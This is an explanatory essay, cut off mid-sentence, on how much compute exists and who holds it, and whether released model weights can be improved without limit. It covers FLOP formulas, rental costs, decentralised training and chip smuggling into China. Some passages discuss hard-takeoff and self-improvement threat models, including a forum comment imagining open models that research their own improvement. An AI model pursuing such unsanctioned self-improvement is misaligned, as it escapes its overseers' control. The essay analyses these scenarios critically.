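# Compute and the repeated improvement of released AI models

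## Released weights, compute and the claim of unlimited improvement

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts to set the strengths of the connections between the simple processing units of a neural network. A large language model has billions of them, and anyone who has the weights and a description of how the units fit together has the model. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, so anyone can download them, run the model and train it further.

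One claim about publicly released weights is that, with enough computing power ("compute"), capability can grow without limit, since each improved model can serve as the starting point for the next round of training. Whether this is right depends on what a release contains, what further training costs, and what "without limit" means.

### What a release contains

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. Most of the raw learning happens in pretraining. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, images or sound and has it predict what comes next, while an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after every mistake. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. Its methods include fine-tuning on selected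 examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Bengio and colleagues call post-training moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive. Running the finished model, which is called inference, also uses compute, and it uses more now that developers train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

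Anyone who downloads a model's published weights gets the benefit of the compute the developer spent on training without paying for it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer keeps the other things that money bought: the training data, the human-labelled examples used in post-training, the chips, and the engineers who remember which experiments failed. Some developers also publish part of their data or describe their methods in a paper, but the weights themselves include neither. A downloader who wants a better model therefore starts far ahead of someone who starts from nothing, but still has to find data, chips and people for every further step.

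Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from model size alone. Someone who downloads a released model can do both without repeating the pretraining. The released model they start with is the base model, and the result is a derived model.

### Counting compute

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the compute of a training run is its total number of FLOP. (Chip makers use the confusingly similar "FLOPS" for operations per second.) The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) help companies work out which duties under the EU's AI Act apply to them, and an annex sets out two ways of estimating the total. One starts from the model:

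C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word-pieces in the training text. The 6 comes from counting operations, as Sevilla, Heim and colleagues explain. Passing a token forward through the network takes two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about six.

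The European Commission offers this formula for some dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts" instead: the network contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few. For these, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page of a research institute that tracks AI trends, counts only the experts that are active. The general form is then

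C ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

and the difference is large. Take an invented model with a trillion parameters, of which 30 billion are active for any one token, and train it on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who put in all trillion parameters by mistake would get 9 × 10^25, more than thirty times too much.

By the same count, inference takes about two operations per active parameter per token, because generating text needs only forward passes. RL combines inference with training, because the model has to write its attempts before the algorithm can learn from them. The formula with a factor of 6 will therefore understate the compute used in a run where the model writes many attempts and trains on few of them.

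Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B, a dense model with 72 billion parameters. Its makers pooled their computers over the internet, coordinated the work with a blockchain, and trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B roughly matches LLaMA 2, which Meta released in 2023, so a scattered group without a large data centre could reach the level of a model about three years old.

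The Commission's other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips actually achieve. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. On the specification sheet that Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* reproduces, its speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 1,979 trillion operations a second, but this assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications. Without it the figure halves, to about 989 trillion. At 40% utilisation one H100 then performs

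989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day

and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 H100s about 29 days. Covenant-72B's total would take the same machines about a day and a half.

Utilisation is the weak point in this estimate. In older guidance, Sevilla and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for language models, which would lengthen the 29 days to 39. The Commission asks only for an estimate that the company believes accurate to within 30%. These figures are good enough to distinguish 10^24 from 10^25, but their second digit is unreliable.

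Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* expresses everyone's chip holdings in H100-equivalents (H100e), so one million Google chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and uses 16-bit speed only for chips that cannot do 8-bit. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, twice its 16-bit speed of 989 trillion. Multiplying a count of H100e by 989 trillion is therefore reliable for 16-bit training only if the chips behind the count have the same two-to-one ratio between the speeds. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer who can train in 8-bit may also reach a given number of FLOP in about half the time it would take in 16-bit.

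### Where the claim comes from

In December 2015 Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI and promised to make its work available to everyone. The blogger Scott Alexander objected the same month in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a careful developer, Dr. Good, who discovers and publishes the basic principles of AI but holds off on building anything superhuman until he has tested it. A careless rival, Dr. Amoral, downloads the plans, "sticks them in his supercomputer" and turns the system on. The argument relied on the possibility of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from weak AI to superhuman AI. Alexander thought that once researchers had the principles, human-level intelligence might take little more than a larger number of simulated neurons, and superintelligence might take "adding another zero". If so, publishing the principles would let the least careful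 developer determine how soon superhuman AI is built.

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent a link to the essay to Musk, one of the people it was about, as shown by emails from the lawsuit between Musk and Altman reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever summarized the danger as someone unscrupulous "with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" building an unsafe AI from published work. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI released that passage eight years later, during its dispute with Musk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024).

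Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that hardware made the scenario less likely. The first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and the winner of the race would already be using them fairly efficiently, so neither resources nor efficiency could increase much further. He added that intelligence also depends on knowledge, which a system can gather only as fast as it can interact with the world. A secret project of the necessary size would be hard to hide, so governments could find and stop it. But Hibbard also expected the few early owners to use intelligence to make money and money to buy more intelligence, and so to pull ahead of everyone else.

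In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) noted that people disagreed about openness both within the AI safety community and outside it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was also worried about AI risk, judged in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that the short-term effects of more openness were mostly beneficial in expectation.

By 2024, companies were publishing trained weights. In *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2024) argued that a release could be more dangerous than it first appeared. OpenAI's o1 had just shown that post-training could make a model of roughly GPT-4's level produce long, useful reasoning. Earlier, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero had shown that a system could gain skill from compute without additional data. If someone combined the two approaches and automated the labelling, they could cheaply apply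 the new post-training to weights that were already public. Nesov called this an "overhang". A company might test its next model honestly, find it not especially dangerous and publish it, and a few months later outsiders would know how to make it much stronger.

One commenter in the discussion under *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* imagined an open model with o1-style reasoning that anyone could run for as long as they could pay. It would research how to improve itself and its open descendants, which would then do the same. The commenter's one consolation was that most people would lack the compute to pretrain the next generation. The thread mentions models of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP as the next step in scale. By the formulas, training one would occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly five months.

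One participant in the thread objected that research had shown models degenerating once too much of their training data is machine-made, and was told that this doesn't seem to happen if the original data stay in the mix. People who download a model don't have its original data, although they can collect much of the public web again. Another participant dismissed the best-known demonstration of automated research at the time as bunk. The doubt that AI can do open-ended research has held up better than most doubts from 2024. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a 2026 experiment in which frontier agents had six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results.

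Alexander returned to the subject in August 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He wrote that he and others had objected to OpenAI's plan because they did not yet know about compute, training or scaling, and assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. If they had been right, anyone with an open model could have been their own frontier laboratory. In reality, he wrote, people with an open model can "use it but not improve upon it".

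That memory is a little unfair to the earlier debate, which did discuss a supercomputer and Sutskever's overwhelming amount of hardware. But the debate did not consider that most of the compute might already have gone into the published object. Dr. Amoral got plans and had to supply all the compute, whereas someone who downloads weights today gets the results of a great deal of compute but often knows less about how to do the next step.

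The remark is also too strong if taken literally. The same essay points out that anybody can download weights and retrain the model to hack, and the software company Cursor says it built its Composer 2 and 2.5 models by training an open model with more additional compute than the original developer had used. A weaker claim holds up, that very few downloaders can improve a model enough to matter at the frontier, which Alexander puts about six months ahead of the best open weights. How many can improve a model, and by how much, depends on their budgets and the returns to added compute.

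### Three meanings of "unbounded"

People who say that improvement is unbounded may mean quite different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The weakest version of the claim is that there is *no known ceiling*, meaning that nobody has found a level of capability at which further training of a released model stops helping. This describes the evidence so far. It can be true even if each gain takes more compute than the last, and it can't be used to predict how fast models will improve.

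A stronger claim is *growth for as long as compute grows*, meaning that more compute reliably produces more capability and the limit is how much compute anyone can get. A shortage of chips or electricity would slow progress without refuting this claim. Bengio and colleagues list a plateau from bottlenecks in data or energy as one plausible course up to 2030. Of those two bottlenecks, only running out of useful data would count against the claim.

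Even with unlimited money, compute for a single training run may stop growing. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) estimates that with existing high-bandwidth connections between chips, the delay in moving data begins to hurt utilisation at around 10^30 FLOP and becomes an absolute barrier at around 10^31, which it placed about seven years away. Better connections might allow runs at most a hundred times larger. Beyond that, developers would have to change the training, for instance by using larger batches or wider and shallower networks, so that more of the work could run in parallel. Still, 10^31 FLOP is a million times the 29-day run worked out above. The delay limits how much training fits into a given period, so somebody who kept training the same model for many years could use more compute in total.

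The strongest version of the claim is *accelerating growth on a fixed stock of compute*, in which progress speeds up without more chips because the models find better ways to use the existing ones. Alexander's hard takeoff was close to this, and so was the LessWrong comment, up to the point where the cost of pretraining became an obstacle. Hibbard denied this version in reply.

A fixed cluster of 10,000 H100s, running all year at 40% utilisation, delivers about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and ten times that over ten years. If we assume, as a simplification, that each tenfold increase in total compute raises capability by an equal step, an owner who just keeps training gains one step between the end of year one and the end of year ten, and the next by the end of year one hundred. Under this assumption, capability keeps rising without limit, but more and more slowly.

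Better methods can offset that by raising algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute produces. If efficiency doubles every year, the owner gets roughly steady progress from the same machines. Progress accelerates only if the doubling time keeps getting shorter, so each round of improvement must make the next one come sooner.

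## Compute held by companies and compute for rent

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100e of AI compute by the end of 2025. The 10,000 H100s in the last example are about one two-thousandth of that total. Anyone who wants to train a released model further has to buy or rent part of that compute. A few companies own most of it, and some of the heaviest users own almost none.

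### The world stock

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that Epoch published a total of more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. The difference from 20 million seems to be one more quarter of sales, since Epoch estimates that about 16 million H100e had been sold by September 2025.

These figures are estimates, because chip makers rarely publish exact sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from revenue, company statements and analysts' reports, and in most of its ranges the high end is about twice the low end. It leaves out the smaller chip makers and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. It also counts chips when they are delivered, which may be weeks or months before they are installed in a data centre. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if that delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if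 it is two.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of Nvidia chips. The total stock tripled in 2025. It will reach 50 million H100e by the end of 2026 if it grows 2.5-fold that year, or 60 million if it triples again. Google's chips alone added 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, based on the shipments of its supplier Broadcom in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a tenth of the computing power of all chips sold up to the end of 2025.

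At this pace, a cluster's share of the world's compute halves about every nine months if its owner doesn't expand it. The owner can keep improving a model and still fall behind companies that keep buying more compute.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. In a separate Epoch AI dataset of AI supercomputers, industry's share of the computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

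These shares describe ownership, and when a laboratory rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hardly appear among the owners. For users there is a separate set of estimates, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers everything the five leading laboratories use for research, training and inference:

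| Laboratory | H100e in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Source of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company, some rented |
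| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported, because OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation, and splits the added power among the types. An H100 uses about 1,450 watts, counting its share of the server and other equipment. The newer GB200 uses about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so the result depends a good deal on how many of the newer chips OpenAI got. As a check, Epoch also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025, $16.3 billion, and the going rental prices, and got 1.64 million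 H100e. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when the cloud bill gives 506,000 and the power figure 384,000.

The figure for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence, a memo in which OpenAI gave its investors an estimate of its rival's capacity. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have grown mostly late in the year, or that its chips may be cheaper.

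OpenAI thus used between 10% and 15% of the compute running at the end of 2025, depending on the installation delay. The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the total if 16 million were running, or about half if only 12 million were. The rest of the world's chips run recommendation systems for advertising and social media, generate images and video, serve open-weight models and do scientific work, among other things. So much of the world's compute is outside the frontier laboratories, and its users could in principle use it to train released models further.

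That reserve may shrink. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Recent spending is consistent with the start of such a path. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

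But once the two laboratories use most of the industry's chips, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. To keep quadrupling their compute, they would need the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from a level that may already be $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this possible only if AI starts to dramatically speed up the whole economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop at that point, because constant spending would still enlarge the stock of chips for years and the chips would keep improving.

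### How much goes into one model

A laboratory can't use all its compute for a single model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference for its roughly one billion users, and that R&D had received a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent more than half of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. Epoch also estimates that most of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than to the training runs that produce released models, and it sees the same pattern at other laboratories.

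Half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e is 870,000, and less than half of those, at most about 435,000, would be left for final training runs. Over 90 days, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 435,000 H100e would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Anyone who starts from a released model has to pay for experiments too, since each round of training raises new questions about data, task design and settings.

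### What 90 days of compute costs

The price of an H100 on a one-year rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s through 2024, according to Epoch AI. Prices rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. A price of $3 an hour is therefore a reasonable assumption for late 2026, though large customers with multi-year contracts probably pay less.

At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, one H100 performs 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, as worked out earlier, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. At $3 an hour, those 90 days cost $6,480. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs about 3,250 chips and $21 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs ten times as much of both. Several AI laws attach duties to these two amounts of compute.

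The open model for comparison is Kimi K2.5, the base model of Cursor's Composer 2. It was one of the leading open models when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in January 2026. According to Moonshot's reports on Kimi K2 and K2.5, it has 32 billion active parameters and was pretrained on about 30 trillion tokens in two stages. Pretraining therefore took about 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 30 × 10^12, or roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

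The table uses Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, as the largest single site. Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100e in July 2026. The other three sizes are illustrative.

| Who | H100e | FLOP in 90 days | Rent at $3 an hour | Compared with Kimi K2.5 | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 | 3.4 × 10^27 | $7.1 billion | 560 times | 6.4 hours | 2.7 days |
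| Well-funded start-up | 4,000 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $26 million | 2 times | 73 days | 2 years |
| University | 300 | 9.2 × 10^23 | $1.9 million | 15% | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| Individual | 1 | 3.1 × 10^21 | $6,480 | 0.05% | 800 years | 8,000 years |

The figures could easily be off by a factor of two. Training in 8-bit arithmetic might nearly halve the times, and RL may use the chips less fully than pretraining. The rent for Colossus 2 is also hypothetical, since nobody could rent a million chips at the rate charged for one.

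To match the compute used to pretrain Kimi K2.5, a good open model, a start-up would need about 1,950 H100s for 90 days, at a cost of $13 million. Many ordinary venture-backed companies can raise that. Matching the compute of a frontier-sized run like Grok 4 would take 160,000 chips and about a billion dollars, which very few companies can afford.

The individual's row is more theoretical than it looks. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters in total, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per parameter, holding the weights alone takes 13 H100s. Training requires extra memory. An individual could instead rent 16 chips for five and a half days, for the same money and total FLOP. That would be enough to process about 16 billion tokens, 0.05% of what Moonshot used. With a small dense model of 8 billion parameters, the same budget would cover about 64 billion tokens, which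 is enough to train a model in a new speciality but hardly enough to repeat its general training.

Renting makes more sense than buying for a single run. Epoch AI uses a price of about $25,000 for an H100, nearly a year's rent, and a buyer also needs servers, a building and electricity. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

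### From a budget to a training run

A given budget buys less training than the table implies, partly because other customers have already rented many of the chips. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, so it keeps its chips for years, and Epoch AI notes that much of the remaining cloud capacity is also under long-term contract. A start-up that wants 4,000 chips for three months has to compete with the largest customers, who will sign for much longer.

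Those customers also pay to take over capacity from others. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If the full $15 billion paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.70 per H100e-hour, nearly twice the figure in the table. The actual price is lower by an unknown amount because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium. Supply and demand are both growing. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud and internet companies were set to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and that this was still not buying enough compute to meet all the demand.

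A training run on thousands of chips also needs very fast links between them, because they exchange results constantly. Four thousand H100s scattered over ten data centres can answer users' questions, because each small group of chips can work alone, but they aren't a cluster for ordinary training. Several customers may also share a site. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor as the users of Colossus 2. Cursor got access through a partnership with xAI to develop models together. As part of that deal, SpaceX, xAI's parent, took an option to buy Cursor, and it had bought the company by August 2026. Cursor, which is behind the best-known case of heavy training on a released model, thus has access to the largest known site, which few other users of open weights could get.

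Electricity limits the largest projects most. At Epoch's figure of 1,450 watts per H100, the university's 300 chips draw less than half a megawatt and the start-up's 4,000 just under 6, before cooling. An existing data centre can often supply that much. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 47 megawatts, which requires a site planned well in advance. Colossus 2 grew unusually fast, from no working chips in February 2025 to 280,000 H100e in October and 560,000 the following April. The largest site has doubled in size about every seven months since August 2024, and Meta plans for its Hyperion data centre to have 3.7 million H100e at the beginning of 2028.

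Money seems to be less of an obstacle for the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's building programme and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop frontier compute from growing. Smaller companies may find it harder to borrow because they have less revenue than Anthropic.

Training also requires engineers, because large runs often break down and someone has to find the faulty part and restart from a saved copy. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of about 16,000 H100s, or about one every three hours. The start-up's smaller cluster would fail less often, but the start-up also has fewer engineers, and they have to choose the data and design the RL tasks as well. If it divides its compute as the laboratories do, less than half of its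 4,000 chips will be available for the final run. That run would then have about as much compute as Kimi K2.5's pretraining, rather than twice as much as the table shows.

### Training over the internet

A group that can't get a cluster may try to combine machines in different places instead. In ordinary training, the chips share their corrections to the weights after every step, and the internet is far too slow for that. So each site usually trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, average them, and continue from the average. This greatly reduces the traffic, but the model learns somewhat less from each step.

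The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. It released the model in November 2024. The formula gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP for INTELLECT-1, and Covenant-72B, the 2026 model described earlier, took eight times as much. In the table's terms, training INTELLECT-1 would take 20 H100s for 90 days, and renting them would cost about $130,000. Covenant-72B would take 156 H100s for the same period, at about $1 million, or roughly half of what the university could do.

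Such a group would need about twelve times Covenant-72B's compute to match Kimi K2.5's pretraining, and about a thousand times to match Grok 4. The gap to the frontier doesn't seem to be closing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An eightfold increase in a little over a year is only slightly faster or about the same, depending on the exact dates, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

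Further training with RL suits scattered machines better than pretraining does, because most of the work is inference. Many machines generate attempts at a task and send back the text, which is little data, while one central site updates the weights and occasionally sends out new copies. Prime Intellect tried this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, using contributors' machines to generate the attempts. The group started from QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so it could skip pretraining, the part that is hardest to do over the internet.

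Prime Intellect had made its name with decentralised training, but it trained its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster once it could get one. It again started from open weights, this time GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai. The training took about two months on 512 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. At 40% utilisation, that would be about 10^24 FLOP, twice the total for Covenant-72B. Renting the cluster at $3 per GPU-hour would cost $2.2 million.

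## Compute held by states and within their borders

A government can regulate the use of any chip within its borders, whoever owns or rents it, and can take the chip over in an emergency. A state that wants to train a released model further can therefore draw on more compute than it owns. How much more depends on which chips one counts as available to it.

### Four ways to count

A country's compute can mean the chips on its territory, those its companies own anywhere in the world, those its government owns, or those over which its government has legal power. A single site can count towards different countries under different measures. Stargate UAE, a data centre that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, counts as Emirati by location. But two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are to operate it, and the US government can cut off its supply of American chips, which need a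 US export licence.

| What one counts | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips on the territory (since 2022) | 72% of the world total | About 10% |
| Chips that companies own (end of 2025) | At least 71% | About 5%, without smuggled chips |
| Chips that the government owns | About 0.2% in El Capitan, its best-known large machine | No reliable figure |
| Chips within the government's legal reach | Those on its territory, those its companies hold abroad, and some control over most others | Those on its territory and, less securely, those its companies hold abroad |

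The location shares come from customs records and data on domestic production. The October 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put 72% of all AI compute since 2022 in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself) and the remaining 18% in other countries. If the same shares hold for the 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, about 14 million are in the United States, 2 million in China and 3.6 million in other countries.

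*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted known large clusters and found that the United States had about 75% of their computing power and China 15%. Those clusters hold only some of the world's chips, and the total stock has more than tripled since then. Such counts also depend on what owners disclose. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese cluster data as lower bounds because outsiders can verify only some of the systems. Trade records are probably a better guide to national shares, though they omit shipments that customs officers miss.

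The five large American cloud and internet companies own 71% of the compute, SpaceXAI owns about another 3%, and smaller American companies own some too. American companies therefore probably own a somewhat larger share than the 72% located in the United States, which is plausible because they also run data centres abroad. The two estimates cover different periods and are too rough to show how large the difference is.

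### Why China has 10% by one measure and 5% by another

Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese companies starts from chip makers' sales to them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* groups Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by mainland Chinese customers into a single category. It leaves out chips smuggled into the country in violation of US export controls. Nvidia's accounts don't record the smuggled chips as sales to China.

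There are roughly enough smuggled chips to explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts public allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. That legal and domestic supply was therefore about 1.2 million H100e, or 6% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Adding the median estimate of all smuggling, 660,000 H100e, raises China's total to nearly 1.9 million, or 9%.

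That is close to the 10% from customs records. The agreement is encouraging but not a strict test, because the periods differ and all these estimates have wide margins. Chips that Chinese companies own in other countries have the opposite effect, since they count towards ownership but not location.

Neither figure includes foreign chips that Chinese companies rent. When a Chinese laboratory rents a cluster in Malaysia, the compute counts towards Malaysia's total by location and towards the data centre owner's total by ownership. China's share might therefore exceed 10% if measured by use, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of that share.

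### Where China's chips come from

**Domestic chips.** Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. Nvidia is expected to produce 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power, so its total output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in H100e. At the extremes of the estimates, that figure rises to 6%.

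The main bottleneck in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Chinese makers can't yet produce much of it. Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use memory from a stockpile of foreign parts or from smuggling in 2025, and it expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei relies only on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Chinese memory production will then grow, but Nvidia's chips will be even further ahead.

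Half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, which use slower and more plentiful memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the part of inference in which a model reads its input. Writing the output depends much more on memory speed, and during an RL run the model writes a great many attempts. The figure of 880,000 H100e therefore probably overstates what Huawei's production adds for RL training.

**Legal imports.** Either the US or the Chinese government can cut off China's legal imports of advanced chips. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US government began to require a licence for them in April 2025. The US lifted that restriction in July, but China soon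 restricted H20 imports.

In January 2026, a US rule (Federal Register, 2026) partly reopened sales of certain chips to China. Officials now review applications case by case, and the rule caps the volume at 50% of what the maker sells in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers for unauthorised remote use, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves. Applicants must also list the remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. In April 2026, Epoch AI still considered the effect on actual shipments uncertain.

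Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of compute were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This combines two estimates of the same total, one based on allegations about chips that disappeared from legitimate trade (median 530,000) and the other on reporting about the resale market inside China (median 700,000). An earlier estimate by the analyst Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter *ChinaTalk* was 452,000, which is within the interval.

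Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI allows for a detection rate between 10% and 80%. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the nearly 300,000 H100e in the public allegations, most of which have yet to be proved in court. Smuggling would be a secondary source of China's compute at the low end of the estimated range for smuggled compute, but would have supplied more than half of the country's total at the high end.

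The median is about as much compute as all of SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025, but one laboratory controls SpaceXAI's chips, while the smuggled chips seem to be scattered among many buyers. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, about the size of the university cluster in the earlier table. Other orders were for several thousand. A buyer with several thousand chips could train an open model further on a substantial scale, though far below the frontier.

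**Compute rented abroad.** Chinese companies can also use advanced American chips without bringing them into China. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, subject to restrictions on certain users and purposes. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported that Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia later located about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If those 86,000 are the same mix of types as the chips allegedly missing, they amount to about 190,000 H100e, more than twice the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, described below. How much of that capacity goes to Chinese customers isn't public.

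Without imports or smuggling, China's share of the world's compute would probably fall from about 9% to about 5% in 2026. Huawei's 880,000 H100e would increase the Chinese stock of 1.9 million by almost half, while the world's stock will probably grow to between 50 and 60 million. Other Chinese chip makers would add some compute, but Huawei is the largest. Foreign chips therefore matter a great deal to China's position relative to the frontier, but much less to whether a Chinese company can retrain an open model, which takes only a few thousand chips.

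### What the Horinger site could train

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and other evidence that the site had about 81,000 H100e in August 2026, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Only 19,000 were running until the spring. A second building opened in May and a third in August. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

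At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the site would perform

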